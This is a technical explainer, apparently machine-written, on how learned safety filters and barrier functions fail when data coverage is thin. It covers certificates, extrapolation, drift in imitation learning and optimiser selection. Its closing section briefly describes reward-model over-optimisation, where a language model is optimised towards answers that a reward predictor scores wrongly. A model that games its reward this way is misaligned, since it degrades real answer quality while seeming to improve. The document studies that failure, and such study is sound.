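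Two vehicles have 6 state variables between them, but shifting or turning the whole scene doesn't change the distance between them, so three variables are enough: how far ahead of the first vehicle the second one is, how far to the side it is, and the difference between their headings. On a ten-metre field, two vehicles can be at most about 14 metres apart, so these relative states fit in about 6,300 cells of the size used earlier, one metre by one metre by 36 degrees. Each recorded state of five vehicles contains ten pairs, so 10,000 states supply 100,000 pairs. The pairs from one state aren't independent, but there are about 16 pairs per cell on average, whereas the full state space had $10^{11}$ cells per data point.

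Computing a distance doesn't require a learned model, but determining whether the vehicles can still avoid a collision is harder. The minimum margin over pairs can give the wrong answer because each pair's margin assumes that both vehicles are free to make the best move for that pair, and the best moves for different pairs may conflict.

Suppose vehicles must stay at least half a metre apart, and each has time to move sideways by at most 20 centimetres before they meet. Vehicle A drives down the middle of the field. B and C come towards it side by side, one 25 centimetres to the left of A's line and the other 25 centimetres to the right. Any two of these vehicles would be safe without the third, because A could pass either B or C alone with a gap of 65 centimetres, and B and C are driving in parallel, already half a metre apart.

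But A has to pass between B and C, and it needs half a metre on each side. B and C can get only 90 centimetres apart, and A doesn't have time to go around them. If A moves away from one, it gets closer to the other. The state is unsafe, but a model that takes the minimum over pairs will wrongly classify it as safe, even if it predicts every pair perfectly.

These errors always make a state look safer than it is. If two vehicles can't avoid each other when no others are around, they can't do so in traffic either. So a pairwise model with perfect predictions for each pair can prove that a state is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe.

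Checking groups of three would catch this case, but would require 6 relative numbers instead of 3. It would still miss some conflicts among four vehicles. For example, two vehicles driving side by side, 60 centimetres apart, might meet two more head-on in the same lanes, with time for each vehicle to move 25 centimetres sideways. Any three of the four can pass safely, because they need a total width of one metre and can spread out to 1.1 metres. All four need 1.5 metres, so they can't all pass safely. The decomposition is most useful when the vehicles are spread out enough that at most two of them interact at a time.

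### A known parametric form

Engineers sometimes know the form of the rule that separates safe from unsafe states but not its numerical values. For example, a rule that keeps $d$ quantities within fixed limits has $2d$ unknowns, a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The number of unknowns grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number of cells in a grid over the state space grows exponentially.

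Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, showed how to infer an unknown rule from an expert who never breaks it. They assume they know what the expert is trying to minimise, such as path length. Any trajectory that does better on this objective than the expert's, while respecting the robot's dynamics, its control limits and the same start and goal, must then break the unknown rule, or the expert would have chosen it. They sample many of these better trajectories at random, then look for an unsafe region that contains at least one state from each sampled trajectory and no demonstrated state.

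This first version divided the space into grid cells and labelled each one safe or unsafe, so the number of unknowns grew exponentially with dimension. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the grid with boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. Many different boxes typically fit the data, so the method guarantees that a state is safe or unsafe only if all of those boxes agree, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

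One test of the method used a simulated arm with seven joints. The hidden rule limited the gripper's position and orientation, six numbers in all, as if the arm were carrying a full cup near a person. Two of the three orientation angles had to stay within about 1.5 degrees of level. The method recovered the limits almost exactly from seven computer-generated demonstrations, and every guarantee was correct. With five demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality, it slightly overestimated the unsafe region, partly because a person's path is not quite the shortest. For a quadrotor with a 12-number state, it recovered limits on three rotation rates from two demonstrations.

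A neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories (70,000 for the arm with computer-generated demonstrations and 30,000 for the quadrotor) was less accurate in both cases. The gap was wider for the quadrotor, whose dynamics made it hard to generate enough unsafe trajectories.

The method had only two or seven demonstrations, but it also had the expert's objective, a simulator and the form of the rule. The researchers had also chosen demonstrations that pressed against the limits. On a simpler problem, a U-shaped obstacle in two dimensions, they used six chosen demonstrations in one test and 35 with random starts and goals in another. The method still learned the obstacle's shape from the random demonstrations, but its coverage of the unsafe region grew more slowly.

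However, the guarantees depend on the assumed form. Chou and colleagues prove that the guaranteed regions are correct if the form is right or allows more boxes than the true shape needs, though extra boxes may leave more states undecided. With too few boxes, both guarantees can fail. In their counterexample, the unsafe region needs two boxes and the model has one. If the data show that two far corners of the region are unsafe, the single box has to cover both, so it wrongly includes safe states between them. The proof also allows the opposite error, where the method could guarantee that an unsafe state is safe.

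The U-shaped obstacle needs three boxes to represent it. Chou and colleagues always used the smallest number that could fit the data. After the second demonstration that number was two, and accuracy fell because the two boxes covered some safe ground. After the third demonstration, two boxes no longer fit the data, and using three removed the error. A diagonal obstacle was harder because no finite number of these boxes matches it exactly. On this obstacle, the neural network did about as well as the boxes, helped by the low dimension and a large supply of unsafe trajectories.

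Adding boxes doesn't help if the formula omits a variable that matters. A handful of demonstrations could determine the radius in the point robot's distance formula, but that formula would be invalid for the fixed-speed car whatever the radius, because it omits the heading.

Chou and colleagues point out that data alone can't show how many boxes are enough, because the demonstrations may never come up against some part of the unsafe region. Someone has to use knowledge of the problem to set an upper limit on the number of boxes. The data can show that a form is too simple, as the third demonstration did for the U, but only if an expert happens to go somewhere the form gets wrong.

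## How does thin coverage become a wrong safety verdict?

Engineers who train a neural network usually don't know the form of the rule that separates safe from unsafe states. Their data can then support a verdict about an unrecorded state only if there is a limit on how fast the network's output changes as the state changes. With such a limit, they can prove that a learned control barrier function (CBF) is valid near the data. Farther from the data, the verdict depends on how the network extrapolates and on the labels given to states that no expert visited.

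### How far one data point reaches

A function $h$ is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose a safety predictor outputs a positive margin $\gamma$ at a data point $x_i$. At any other state $x$,

$$h(x) \ge \gamma - L\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert,$$

so the output stays positive everywhere within a distance of $\gamma/L$. With a margin of 0.1 and $L=6$, that radius is about 0.017. Multiplying the whole function by ten doesn't help, because $\gamma$ and $L$ both grow tenfold.

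The radius only shows where the prediction keeps its sign. A model that outputs 1 for every state has $L=0$ and an unlimited radius, but it is useless for telling safe states from unsafe ones. To conclude that the verdict is correct, engineers also need a reason to believe that the states around the data point are safe.

### The proof for a learned CBF

Robey and colleagues combine the Lipschitz argument with two other sources of information: a written distance rule and the equations of motion. Let $D$ be the union of their balls around expert states, each with radius $\epsilon$. The researchers sample the unsafe layer around $D$, or *shell*, until every state in it is within $\bar\epsilon$ of a sample. They then look for a function $h$ that meets three requirements at the samples, each with a limit on spacing:

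| Requirement at the samples | Limit on spacing | What then holds between samples |
|---|---|---|
| $h \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at expert states well inside $D$ | $\epsilon \le \gamma_{\text{safe}}/L_h$ | $h$ is non-negative in the balls around those states |
| $h \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at shell samples | $\bar\epsilon < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L_h$ | $h$ is negative throughout the shell |
| The expert's action satisfies the CBF inequality with $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ to spare | $\epsilon \le \gamma_{\text{dyn}}/L_q$ | The same action works throughout the ball around that state |

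Here $L_h$ bounds how fast $h$ changes, and $L_q$ bounds how fast the slack in the CBF inequality changes when the state changes but the action doesn't.

If all of this holds, the theorem guarantees that the states in $D$ with $h \ge 0$ form a non-empty set, that none of them breaks the distance rule, and that some action always keeps the system inside the set. The theorem is local, so a state counts as safe only if $h$ is non-negative there *and* the state lies in the region that the samples cover.

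The last requirement in the table relies on what the expert did, although a CBF only needs some suitable action to exist. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues) points out that this may be conservative, because a better action than the expert's may be available. The paper also extends the theorem to systems whose state sometimes jumps, such as a walking robot when its foot strikes the ground. The data must then be dense enough for the smooth motion and, separately, for the jumps. A recording of a walk contains many moments of smooth motion for each footfall, so coverage probably runs out first at the jumps.

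Errors in measuring the state have the same effect as sparser data. For systems that estimate their state from a camera, Lindemann and colleagues add the largest estimation error to the spacing before applying the Lipschitz condition. A spacing of 0.017 with an estimation error of up to 0.05 counts as a spacing of 0.067, which requires about four times the margin for the same slope.

### The case with two state variables

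In the ring-shaped example that Robey and colleagues checked in full, $\epsilon$ was 0.01666 and $\bar\epsilon$ was 0.0333, with a safe margin of 0.1 and an unsafe margin of 0.3. The function could therefore change by at most

$$\frac{0.1}{0.01666}\approx 6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.3}{0.0333}\approx 9$$

per unit of distance near the safe and the unsafe samples respectively. It also had to fall from 0.1 to −0.3 between the outermost track labelled safe and the unsafe samples beyond it, which were about 0.167 away. That takes an average slope of only 2.4, so there was room to spare. The condition on the expert's actions was much stricter. Its margin was 0.01, which limits $L_q$ to about 0.6.

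The researchers report that the learned function met the conditions, but they measured its slopes at the data points, while the theorem needs the steepest slope anywhere in the surrounding ball. Their check was therefore slightly weaker than the theorem requires, though the difference is probably minor because the balls are so small and the function is built from smooth waves.

Even here the certificate covers much less than the data do. The region $D$ is a ring with radii from about 0.13 to 0.47. The certified safe set runs from about 0.23 to 0.4, which gives it half the thickness of $D$ and about 53 per cent of its area. The rest of $D$ contains nothing dangerous, but it is left out because the function needs that space to fall from its safe margin to its unsafe one.

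### Why more dimensions leave less to certify

Under these conditions, a single trajectory can't certify anything. Suppose one slope limit $L$ applies throughout. In a thin tube around a lone trajectory, the edge of $D$ is only $\epsilon$ from the recorded state, and some unsafe sample lies within $\bar\epsilon$ of that edge. The function must then fall by $\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ over a distance of at most $\epsilon+\bar\epsilon$. But the spacing limits in the table keep the possible fall over that distance below the required amount, so no function can meet all the requirements.

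Robey and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring a safe margin only at expert states at least $(\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}})/L_h$ from every unsafe sample. No state on a lone trajectory is that far from the unsafe samples. A recorded state counts towards the certificate only when other data surround it on every side, and each extra dimension adds two sides. In the two-variable case, they surrounded the states by supplementing three circular trajectories with many short ones across the ring.

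Larger balls would close the gaps between trajectories, but the distance rule excludes any data point closer than $\epsilon$ to a safety limit, because its ball would cross the limit. Suppose every state variable has a lower and an upper safety limit, one unit apart, and the data are 10,000 random states between these limits. To leave no gaps, $\epsilon$ must be at least the average distance from a state to its nearest data point. That distance is at least 0.022 with 3 state variables, 0.14 with 6 and 0.54 with 15. At most 87 per cent of the data points then remain with 3 variables and 14 per cent with 6. With 15, no ball of the required size fits between the limits, so nothing can be certified.

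The aircraft problem has six state variables, so covering it at the spacing that worked for the ring would take about 31 billion points. Robey and colleagues trained on flights from 400 starts, so each flight would have to supply nearly 80 million well-placed states. They report full verification only for the two-variable system.

Neural networks make the check harder still. Robey and colleagues note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so it can be infeasible for large networks. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives a quick but loose upper bound. If the bound is twice the true value, every certified radius halves, and the data needed grow by a factor of 64 with 6 state variables and 32,768 with 15. The condition on actions also needs a bound on how fast the network's gradient changes. The only general method Robey and colleagues knew for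 this was to sample the gradient after training, which can miss the point where it changes fastest.

As the dimension grows, a certificate that meets its conditions therefore covers a smaller share of the states, and eventually none, but it doesn't become false. The learned CBF still kept the aircraft apart for every starting state in the test, so the lack of a certificate doesn't make a model wrong. Without a certificate, though, the test flights are the only evidence, and they can't support verdicts about states unlike the ones they visited.

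### What a model outputs far from its data

Many networks use *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one. Along a straight line away from the data, the state eventually enters a final region, where the output changes at a constant rate. If a classifier turns its output $z$ into a probability of "safe" with $1/(1+e^{-z})$, a constant upward slope pushes that probability towards 1. For example, $z$ might be 2 at the edge of the data, which gives a probability of 88 per cent, and rise by 0.5 per unit of distance. Ten units farther out, the probability would be 99.9 per cent, although there is no data beyond the edge to support the increase.

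*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100 per cent as the input moves infinitely far in almost any direction. Because the result holds in the limit, it doesn't guarantee high confidence at the distances a vehicle can reach on a ten-metre field. It also doesn't determine which class receives the high confidence, so the verdict may be "unsafe". But it does mean that low confidence can't serve as a general warning that a state is far from the data.

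Other model families extrapolate differently but no more reliably. Far from the data, a network built from units that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, usually approaches a constant output in each direction. The function that Robey and colleagues fitted to the ring is a weighted sum of 200 cosine waves. Such a sum averages zero over the whole plane, so it must be positive in some distant places and negative in others, regardless of whether those states are safe. Their theorem applies only to the sampled region. A filter that evaluates $h$ without checking whether the state lies in that region would classify a distant state as safe wherever $h$ is positive.

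Extrapolation sometimes works. When Robey and colleagues started their two-variable system well outside the region where the certificate was valid, it still moved into the certified ring. They attribute this to the smoothness they imposed during training. But no obstacle lay between those starting points and the ring, so the test couldn't show what happens when a danger missing from the data is in the way.

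### Labelling the states that nobody visited

The labels for unvisited states affect whether a model errs toward calling states safe or unsafe. A rule that treats all unfamiliar states as unsafe mostly produces needless caution, but only where it assigns labels.

When samples densely fill the shell that Robey and colleagues place around the experts' region, missing demonstrations make the learned CBF cautious, because safe states in the shell are labelled unsafe. In the aircraft test, the learned CBF made the aircraft pass farther apart than a hand-derived one did. False safe verdicts can occur beyond the shell, where $h$ has no labels, and in gaps between the shell's samples. Such gaps become hard to avoid as the dimension grows, because the shell's volume grows relative to the region's. If the region is a ball and the shell is one-tenth as thick as the ball's radius, the shell has a third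 of the ball's volume in 3 dimensions, three-quarters in 6 and more than three times the ball's volume in 15.

The *robust output control barrier function* (ROCBF) method of Lindemann and colleagues relabels the outermost expert states as unsafe instead of sampling a shell. According to Yang and Sibai, it finds those states with a reverse nearest-neighbour rule. Such rules count how many other points have a given point among their nearest neighbours, and treat a low count as a sign that the point is at the boundary. Relabelling avoids filling a high-dimensional shell with samples, but the relabelled states were safe when the expert visited them, so the method rules out some of the states with the best evidence of safety.

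The theorem behind ROCBF still requires unsafe samples throughout the surrounding layer, but the expert data covers only the states that experts visited. The algorithm therefore checks the conditions after training and, if they fail, adjusts the settings and tries again. Lindemann and colleagues accept that meeting every condition may not be possible in practice. In high dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its boundary. Relabeling every state there would leave few safe examples, while relabeling only some would leave gaps in the boundary.

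Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, use recordings that include collisions. They label the collision state unsafe and leave the last few states before it unlabelled, since nobody knows when the collision became unavoidable. During training, a second network proposes the safest action for each unlabelled state. They label the state safe if that action leads to a state that the CBF predicts is safe and an OOD detector classifies as in-distribution, and unsafe otherwise. They use the detector because a state far from the data usually leads to other states far from the data, where the CBF's prediction is unreliable.

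With a perfect detector, missing data would cause only needless caution under this rule. Yu and colleagues use a pair of classifiers as the detector, trained on the labelled safe and unsafe states, and it accepts a state when both scores clear their thresholds. Neither score measures distance from the data, so a state far from the data would pass if both classifiers confidently scored it as safe. The rule could then label an unsafe state as safe and train the CBF on that label.

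Yu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot moving among pedestrians, with an 11-dimensional state and 40 minutes of manual driving data, or about 16,000 time steps. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for a standard learned CBF and 26 for the best conventional navigation software. The lead over the conventional software is too small to be strong evidence that the new method is better. The lead over the standard CBF is large, but it can't all be attributed to the labelling rule, because the new method also changed how the CBF handles data from drivers of varying caution. Yu and colleagues attribute all of their method's failures to pedestrians who moved in ways that the training data didn't contain.

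### Inferring the constraint from what experts avoid

Yang and Sibai use *inverse constraint learning*, which infers danger from how an expert's behavior departs from that of a controller that ignores safety. They simulate that controller with a filter that blocks actions leading to states currently believed unsafe. They then train a network to output −1 for states the expert visited and +1 for states the simulated runs visited, and repeat the simulation with the updated constraint. Finally, they use the learned constraint to label a fresh set of simulated states and train a CBF on those labels.

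The loss function shows what the labels mean. If $s$ simulated states and $e$ expert states lie near a given point, the network minimises $s(1-c)^2+e(1+c)^2$ there, and the best output is

$$c=\frac{s-e}{s+e}.$$

Yang and Sibai mark a state unsafe when $c$ reaches a threshold, which was 0.6 for two of their four systems. At 0.6, a state is marked unsafe if the simulated runs visited its neighbourhood at least four times as often as the expert did. If the simulated runs visit a state's neighbourhood and the expert never did, $c=1$ and the state is marked unsafe, so missing demonstrations make the model needlessly cautious. The data don't determine $c$ in regions that neither visited, so states there can be wrongly marked safe or unsafe.

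In theory, an ideal version of this method recovers exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable, provided the demonstrations cover enough of the remaining states. The experiments compared the method with ROCBF and with a CBF trained on the same simulated states with their true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that collided or entered the forbidden states, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

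| System | Numbers in the state | ROCBF | Inverse constraint learning | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 2 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 3 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

ROCBF's only fault with the point robot was excess caution. With the pendulum, its boundary rule misclassified states near the balance point, which was the goal, as the edge of the data and labelled them unsafe. The car and drone collisions are harder to explain by caution alone. One plausible cause is that ROCBF has labels only where the expert went, so the filter has to extrapolate once the vehicle leaves that region. The car and drone collision rates also varied widely, with spreads of 23 and 25 percentage points. Yang and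 Sibai ran ROCBF as a baseline for their own method, and ROCBF's inventors might have tuned it better.

With true labels, the simulated states were enough to keep drone collisions rare, even though the state had six dimensions. Most of the collisions under inverse constraint learning therefore came from wrong labels rather than too few training states. A simulator can generate as many states as needed, but not the expert's judgement about them. Yang and Sibai had 60 drone demonstrations, whose starting states differed only slightly in height and tilt.

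The table does not isolate the effect of dimension, because the systems also differ in their dynamics, tasks and number of demonstrations. A training shortcut contributed to the drone's collisions: trying actions from a coarse grid instead of retraining the CBF at every round. Removing the shortcut raised the success rate from 77.2 to 87.6 per cent and made training take about 25 per cent longer.

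The labels also depend heavily on the threshold. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for the point robot and the drone, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum, and found that a poor choice could ruin the result. They suggest searching for the best value on validation data. That is easy in an experiment where the researchers know which states are failures, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify those states. Someone would then have to recognise failures in the validation runs, or choose the threshold without knowing how many false safe verdicts it allows.

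## Why do deployed systems reach states that the data missed?

A dataset can safely omit most possible states if the system never reaches them. Systems reach states outside the data in two main ways. In *drift*, small errors carry a system away from the recorded trajectories, and its errors then grow. In *selection*, an optimiser compares the predicted outcomes of many actions and picks one whose prediction is too favourable, which is most likely where data are scarce.

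### Drift: how small errors add up

*Behaviour cloning* uses ordinary prediction methods to fit a policy to an expert's recorded states and actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation differs from ordinary prediction because the policy's actions determine which states it faces next. They derive an error bound that grows with the square of the *horizon*, the number of steps in the task.

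A short calculation gives the same growth. Suppose that, on the expert's states, the policy departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. The policy stays on the expert's path until its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, and it can add at most 1 to the cost of each of the $H-t+1$ steps that remain. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

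$$\epsilon\,\bigl(H+(H-1)+\dots+1\bigr)=\epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

For a 200-step drive with $\epsilon=0.001$, a test on the expert's states would find one mistake in every five drives. The bound on the extra cost is 20, a tenth of the largest possible total cost. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the bound.

The bound assumes the policy never recovers from a mistake, so a policy that steers back towards the expert's path will do better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) reduces the growth to linear by training the policy on the states it reaches itself, with an expert to show the right action there. But this requires letting an imperfect policy drive. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) adds that such methods lose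 their guarantee when even the expert can't recover from a mistake, and a collision is such a mistake.

### Why continuous actions are harder

The classical bound also assumes that a policy can match the expert's action exactly, which is reasonable for chess moves but not for steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable with bounded slope. After $n$ exact measurements, a learner can predict the function to within about $1/n$. Yet in the worst case its prediction almost never equals the true value, so $\epsilon$ stays at 1 and the bound is useless.

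They also prove that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$, even in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance die away quickly both under the expert's control and with no control. They call a policy "simple" if it uses only the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds is the same everywhere. For some of these stable systems, the error of a simple policy in use is at least of order $1.05^H$ times the error that a learner can achieve on the expert's states, up to a fixed cap. Over 200 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000.

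The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two state variables, and near the origin the demonstrations show only the second one varying. The expert's actions cancel the second variable's effect on the first, and a policy that imitates them does the same. Whether the system stays stable depends on how the policy responds to an error in the first variable, which no demonstration shows.

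Let $a$ be that response per unit of error. For one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies the error by $|1.5+a|$ in the first system and by $|a-0.875|$ in the second. The first system's expert uses $a=-1.5$ and the second's uses $a=0.875$, so each removes the error in one step. No single value of $a$ keeps both factors below 1. The larger factor is smallest at $a=-0.3125$, where both are about 1.19 and an error grows about 31-fold in 20 steps.

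If the system may be unstable without control, the factor rises to $2^H$, again up to a cap, and no method that learns only from expert data avoids it. This theorem applies only when the system has enough state variables for the length of the task, at least 48 for 200 steps.

These are worst-case results, and many real tasks are probably much easier. But Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable system built for the proof and trained policies to control it. During training, the policies' error when controlling the system rose while their error on held-out expert data fell, so engineers who looked only at the held-out error would have concluded that training was going well. Random actions did better than every policy they trained.

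### Covering the directions in which errors grow

Preventing drift doesn't require data in every direction. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended. The noise enters the system through its controls, as a learned policy's errors do, so it pushes the system furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. The recordings show how the expert recovers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this data, the policy's squared error in deployment grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the dynamics are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances.

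On the simulated half-cheetah, one round of this data collection worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly at high noise levels.

Another remedy is *action chunking*, where the policy selects several actions at once and the system executes them without observing the state in between. If the system is stable without feedback, chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially, because each error fades before the policy can respond badly to it. The half-cheetah lacks this stability, and chunking made its performance much worse. Long chunks would also be risky for a vehicle among pedestrians, because it couldn't respond to someone who steps out partway through one.

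### Selection: the lowest estimate is probably too low

Drift takes a system away from the data by accident, whereas an optimiser can do it systematically. Suppose a controller compares 100 actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost:

| | Number of actions | True cost | Typical prediction error | Average of the lowest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to recorded actions | 20 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
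| Unlike any recorded action | 80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.015 |

The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero for every action and a standard deviation equal to the typical error. The model therefore does not systematically underestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. Even so, the controller picks an unfamiliar action more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because one of the 80 almost always has a predicted cost far below its true cost. A safety filter that blocks actions with a predicted cost above 0.4 would let this action through, although its true cost is 0.50.

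More dimensions make this worse because thinner data raise the typical error and because there are more candidate actions. If each vehicle can choose from ten steering commands, there are 10 joint actions for one vehicle, 100 for two and 100,000 for five. If all actions have the same true cost and their errors are independent, the lowest predicted cost is too low by an average of 1.5 standard deviations for one vehicle, 2.5 for two and 4.4 for five. The real increase is likely to be smaller, because similar actions usually have similar errors, which reduces the effective number of candidates.

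Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that a large dataset isn't enough to remove the problem. For any dataset size of at least 500, they construct a choice between two options in which picking the one with the better recorded average loses almost 0.3 in expectation, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens because the worse option appears so rarely in the data that its average can look good by chance.

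One remedy is to penalise each action by an amount that shrinks as its number of samples grows. In the example with 100 actions, adding two standard deviations to each predicted cost reduces the chance of picking an unfamiliar action to about 11 per cent, and adding three reduces it to 0.4 per cent. This calculation assumes that the size of the typical error is known, but a neural network does not supply it automatically. Conservative value training builds a similar penalty into the learning process.

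### Concentrability and its growth with dimension

To write concentrability as a formula, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be how often that pair occurs in the data. (For continuous states, both are probability densities.) Rashidinejad and colleagues define the concentrability of $\pi$ as the smallest number $C^\pi$ for which

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

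The policy visits no state-action pair more than $C^\pi$ times as often as it occurs in the data distribution, so a model with average error $e$ on that distribution has average error at most $C^\pi e$ on the pairs the policy visits.

Suppose that $d$ coordinates describe a state-action pair and vary independently, both in the data and under the policy. Each density is then a product over the coordinates, so the largest ratio of policy density to data density is the product of the largest ratios for the individual coordinates. If that ratio is 1.5 for every coordinate, $C^\pi=1.5^d$. A ratio of 1.5 is a mild mismatch, which occurs, for example, if the data are spread evenly over the two halves of each axis and the policy spends three-quarters of its time in one half.

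| Coordinates | Largest ratio | Typical ratio on the policy's visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 58 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 438 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 14 |

With 15 coordinates, a model that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of the data could thus be wrong on up to 44 per cent of the policy's visits. With 20 coordinates, the bound allows any error rate up to 100 per cent.

The last column gives the geometric mean for the example with half-axes. It grows much more slowly than the maximum ratio, because the maximum occurs only where every coordinate is in the half that the policy favours. With 20 coordinates, the policy is there 0.3 per cent of the time. The maximum therefore overstates the usual mismatch, but a safety engineer can't ignore a rare combination of conditions if collisions happen under those conditions.

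*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of concentrability that excludes a chosen fraction of the policy's visits. In the 20-coordinate example, excluding the worst-covered 2.4 per cent reduces the ratio from 3,325 to about 370, and excluding 9 per cent reduces it to about 120. Li and colleagues intend further exploration to fill the gap, which for a physical vehicle means driving into the situations that the data lack.

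### Covering every policy or one good one

Some guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require a limit on concentrability for all policies at once, a condition that is nearly impossible to meet in high dimensions. For example, if the data is spread evenly over the $10^{15}$ cells for five vehicles, a policy that keeps the vehicles in one cell has a concentrability ratio of $10^{15}$.

Rashidinejad and colleagues require good coverage of only the best policy, so the dataset may contain many bad actions and miss most of the space. If the best policy produced the data, its concentrability ratio $C$ is 1 in any number of dimensions. With their penalty, the expected loss in simple choice problems is of order $\sqrt{C/N}$ up to a logarithmic factor, where $N$ is the number of samples. Li and colleagues note that $C$ is finite only if the data cover everything the best policy reaches, and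 that real datasets often miss a small but essential part.

Even a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out drift. Zhang and colleagues observe that the exponential errors arise even though expert data have the best possible coverage of the expert. The ratio describes the states that the expert visits, but the imitator reaches other states.

A safety filter also needs broader coverage than a policy learner. The learner can succeed by finding one good way to drive, but the filter has to evaluate every action the controller proposes. If engineers replace the controller, the filter's concentrability changes even though its data and held-out accuracy stay the same.

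### MILO: imitation with partial coverage

Chang and colleagues applied the single-policy idea in a method called MILO (model-based imitation learning from offline data). It uses a small set of expert state-action pairs and a large set of recordings from a much worse policy. The recordings show what happens after many different actions, including mistakes.

MILO first trains several neural networks on the large dataset to predict the next state. It then trains a policy inside this learned simulator to match the expert's states and actions, and adds a penalty wherever the networks' predictions differ. Such differences suggest that the data there are thin, so the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the simulator's errors. MILO also includes an ordinary behaviour-cloning term in the training.

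MILO's theoretical error bound has two parts. The part due to limited expert data grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the corresponding bound for behaviour cloning grows quadratically. The other part also grows quadratically with the horizon, but shrinks as the large dataset grows, provided that this dataset covers what the expert does.

For continuous states, Chang and colleagues replace the density ratio with one that compares how much the expert and the dataset vary in each direction of a set of features. If the features are independent coordinates centred on zero, and the expert's variance in each is at most 1.5 times the dataset's, this ratio is at most 1.5 however many coordinates there are. The exponential growth disappears, but only because the theory assumes that the next state depends on the features in a known, simple way (in one case, as a linear function of them plus noise).

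In tests on five simulated robots, the large datasets each held a million samples from policies that scored 25 to 66 per cent as high as the expert. MILO outperformed behaviour cloning on all five and came close to the expert on three. On the other two, it reached the expert's level once it had one full trajectory's worth of expert samples.

Chang and colleagues then repeated the tests with data from weaker policies. The scores below are fractions of the expert's:

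| Robot | Original dataset | Policy about half as good | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

All these datasets were meant to be the same size, so the decline comes from what the recordings contain. The decline doesn't follow the robot's complexity, since the half-cheetah failed with data that were good enough for the more complicated ant and humanoid. Chang and colleagues used the recording policy's score as a rough stand-in for coverage, and some results varied widely between runs (the hopper's 0.42 has a spread of 0.36).

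Recordings of non-expert behaviour are also hard to use if they never contain exactly the same states as the expert's. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, teach robots to return from unfamiliar states by joining pieces of non-expert recordings into a route back. In a continuous space, two recordings almost never share an exact state, and standard methods often failed to join them. They limited how quickly the policy could change with the state, so that it would consider actions recorded at nearby states. This widened the range of starting positions from which the robots succeeded. The method still needs recordings that pass close to one another, which becomes less likely as the dimension grows.

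### Selection in language models

Engineers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, or against a predictor of harm. The optimiser searches for answers with high predicted reward or low predicted harm, so it can find answers that the predictor scores wrongly. *Reward-model over-optimisation* occurs when the predicted score keeps improving while the real quality of the answers gets worse.

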